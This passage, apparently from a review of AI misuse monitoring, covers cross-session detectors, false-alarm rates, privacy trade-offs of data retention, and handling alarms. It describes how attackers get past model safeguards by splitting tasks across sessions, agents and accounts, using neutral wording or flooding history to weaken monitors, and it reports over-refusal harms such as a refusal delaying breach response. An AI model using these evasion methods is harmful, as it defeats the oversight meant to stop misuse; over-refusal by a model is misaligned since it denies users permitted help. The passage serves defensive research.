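*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar spread between detectors. The researchers set each detector to catch 90% of the attacks in their own benchmark, then ran it on about 1,000 ordinary conversations of 2 to 16 user turns. Two detectors raised no false alarms. A third flagged 11.6% of the conversations, and 20.0% when the researchers set its threshold on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. They had removed conversations containing keywords known to be unsafe, which probably excluded many nurses and novelists, so the two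 detectors' lack of false alarms is weak evidence about the people most likely to trigger one.

Harder tests could use conversations that escalate toward a harmless question, like the sensitive ones that Miah and colleagues wrote for training. The benchmark in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports false alarms separately for plainly harmless traffic and for legitimate work that resembles an attack. A single average would hide frequent false alarms on medical questions if the detector did well on recipes.

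False alarms can also do real damage. The model's refusal during the Hugging Face breach in July delayed the company's response, Cisco Talos reports.

### Tasks split across sessions

The attackers whose prompt logs Cisco Talos studied claimed permission, and some also split risky work across several sessions and files. They built each component separately so that none looked dangerous enough to refuse. Talos calls this effective but does not count the attempts that failed.

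Attackers can also divide the work among AI agents. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that ran campaigns unattended. Its operators gave more than a dozen agents different roles, so no agent had the full objective. According to Talos, the operators also described the tasks with neutral verbs.

A monitor limited to one conversation cannot detect such a plan, because it starts over with each conversation while the attacker keeps everything learned in earlier ones. Suppose Maya had asked each of her five questions about the surprise party in a new conversation. Even a monitor that had information about the party would have started each conversation at 2% and ended it at 8%. Maya would still have reached 95%, because she remembers all five answers.

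Isak and Dressman tested how much splitting a task helps an attacker. They divided two harmful goals into parts and gave the parts to nine models in three ways, for 1,080 runs. An attack succeeded if the combined results met at least half of the criteria on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when all the parts were in one message, 26% when they came one at a time in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts were in separate sessions. Splitting did not noticeably help against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4. Because the study used only two goals, the averages are a rough guide to other kinds of misuse.

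### Linking sessions by account

To catch a split task, a monitor has to combine evidence from all of a user's sessions. The simplest way is to give a model the complete log. Azarafrooz tried this with Claude models. When the attacks were rewritten so that no single session looked suspicious, the monitor's recall fell by about half, even though the log fit easily within the model's context window. A monitor that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments performed better. Each of the two test sets had only 54 scenarios, so these results are preliminary.

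Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a checklist instead. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks which components they supplied. The account's record is

V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n

where v_j is the list of yes-or-no marks for session j. A component stays marked once any session has supplied it, so harmless sessions cannot cancel it and repeated ones add nothing. Magnet flags the account when the record contains a set fraction of the components for any attack. Because it ignores the user's messages, a false claim of purpose does not directly affect the record.

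In a test with 336 scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately had a recall of 44.6%. A detector that kept only the 20 most suspicious messages reached 72.0%, and Magnet reached 75.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from linking the sessions, and Magnet's checklist added little. The checklist helped more when an attacker flooded the history with 25 copies of one session. This lowered Magnet's recall from 73% to 66%, while recall for the detector that kept 20 messages fell from 59% to 43%.

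If half of the scenarios were attacks, the published figures imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the rest. At that rate, if one account in 1,000 belonged to an attacker, only about one flagged account in 49 would be an attacker's. The real false alarm rate could be lower, because the scenarios counted as harmless included some failed attacks.

Simply counting alarms per account would be worse. If a monitor has an independent 3.6% chance of flagging each harmless conversation, someone who has 20 conversations a month has a 52% chance of at least one false alarm. A nurse who asks about overdoses every week would set off many more false alarms than the average user.

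Magnet can recognize only attacks that experts have already broken into components, and an attacker can avoid it by opening several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address. But a whole university may share one address, and the monitor could then flag harmless questions from unrelated people as parts of one attack. An attacker can also split a task among several companies, so that no single company would have the complete record.

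### What linking costs in privacy

A company cannot compare this week's conversations with last week's unless someone has kept them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has stored prompts and replies for its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule also covers business customers whose earlier agreements said Anthropic would keep nothing. One reason Anthropic gives is that a system can recognize retries only by examining many requests together. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them when an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

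Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. The service entered public beta in November, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026).

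OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, which the company was testing with early customers in August. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem and can use that to decide whether to act against an account. A customer who appeals can choose to share the conversations.

Both systems reduce how much the AI company's staff can read, but they also separate the alarm from the information needed to judge it. OpenAI may have to act on only a category and a severity level, which aren't enough to tell a security researcher from a thief. Anthropic's approach gives the decision to people who know what their colleagues are working on. That should work well against a stolen password or a dishonest employee, but poorly if the customer is the attacker.

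### What to do after an alarm

Most tests of monitors assume that an alarm leads to a refusal or ends the conversation. These tests measure how many attacks and harmless conversations the monitor stops, but usually not what users do next.

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, examined what happens when honest users continue the conversation. They used 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity online for a course on social media marketing. Simulated users then either explained themselves over several turns or only objected, rephrased the request and made small talk. For each request, the researchers listed about 18 pieces of harmless information the user needed.

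In their first replies, 14 models each supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of that information. By the end of the conversation, they had supplied 37.0% to 75.2% to users who explained their purpose and 15.3% to 49.6% to users who did not. Users who explained their purpose therefore got more information than extra replies alone would have given them.

It also reduced safety, by amounts that varied widely. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful, the average score for the worst reply in a conversation rose from 1.5 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Some increase is inevitable, because a longer conversation has more replies that could be the worst. Conversations reached similar levels of harm however cautiously the model had started, so a firm first refusal gave no lasting safety advantage.

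These results support asking users about their purpose, but they don't test it directly, because the simulated users were all honest and volunteered their explanations. A fair test would have the model ask the question and include attackers who give the same answers as honest users.

Handing a flagged request to another model avoids a complete refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that small classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and send flagged ones to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless. After researchers at Amazon found a way past them, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more ordinary coding work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data showing no handover in more than 95%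 of sessions.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a revised classifier reduced biology handovers by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly benefiting people with questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework. Defining harmless uses in more detail can therefore prevent many false alarms, though the 85% figure doesn't measure how well the weaker model answers the questions it still receives. Handovers protect only against misuse that the weaker model can't help with, so they would do little to prevent harassment or simple fraud.

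A developer can instead make the same model stricter for certain users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. OpenAI also monitors those accounts with more context, and warns that its safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate work. For conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. When stricter rules apply to a whole account, one mistaken assessment can affect all of an honest user's later conversations.

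Human reviewers can consider information that no classifier has, such as a contract or a call to the user's employer. But at five minutes per alarm, reviewing the 3,700 alarms from 100,000 conversations would take about 307 hours, and reviewing the 262 that remain after the second check in the table would take about 22. Even then, review is usually too slow to decide whether to show the next reply, so it is better suited to decisions about accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe customer-held monitoring, but neither description includes figures for how often reviewers find that an alert was real.
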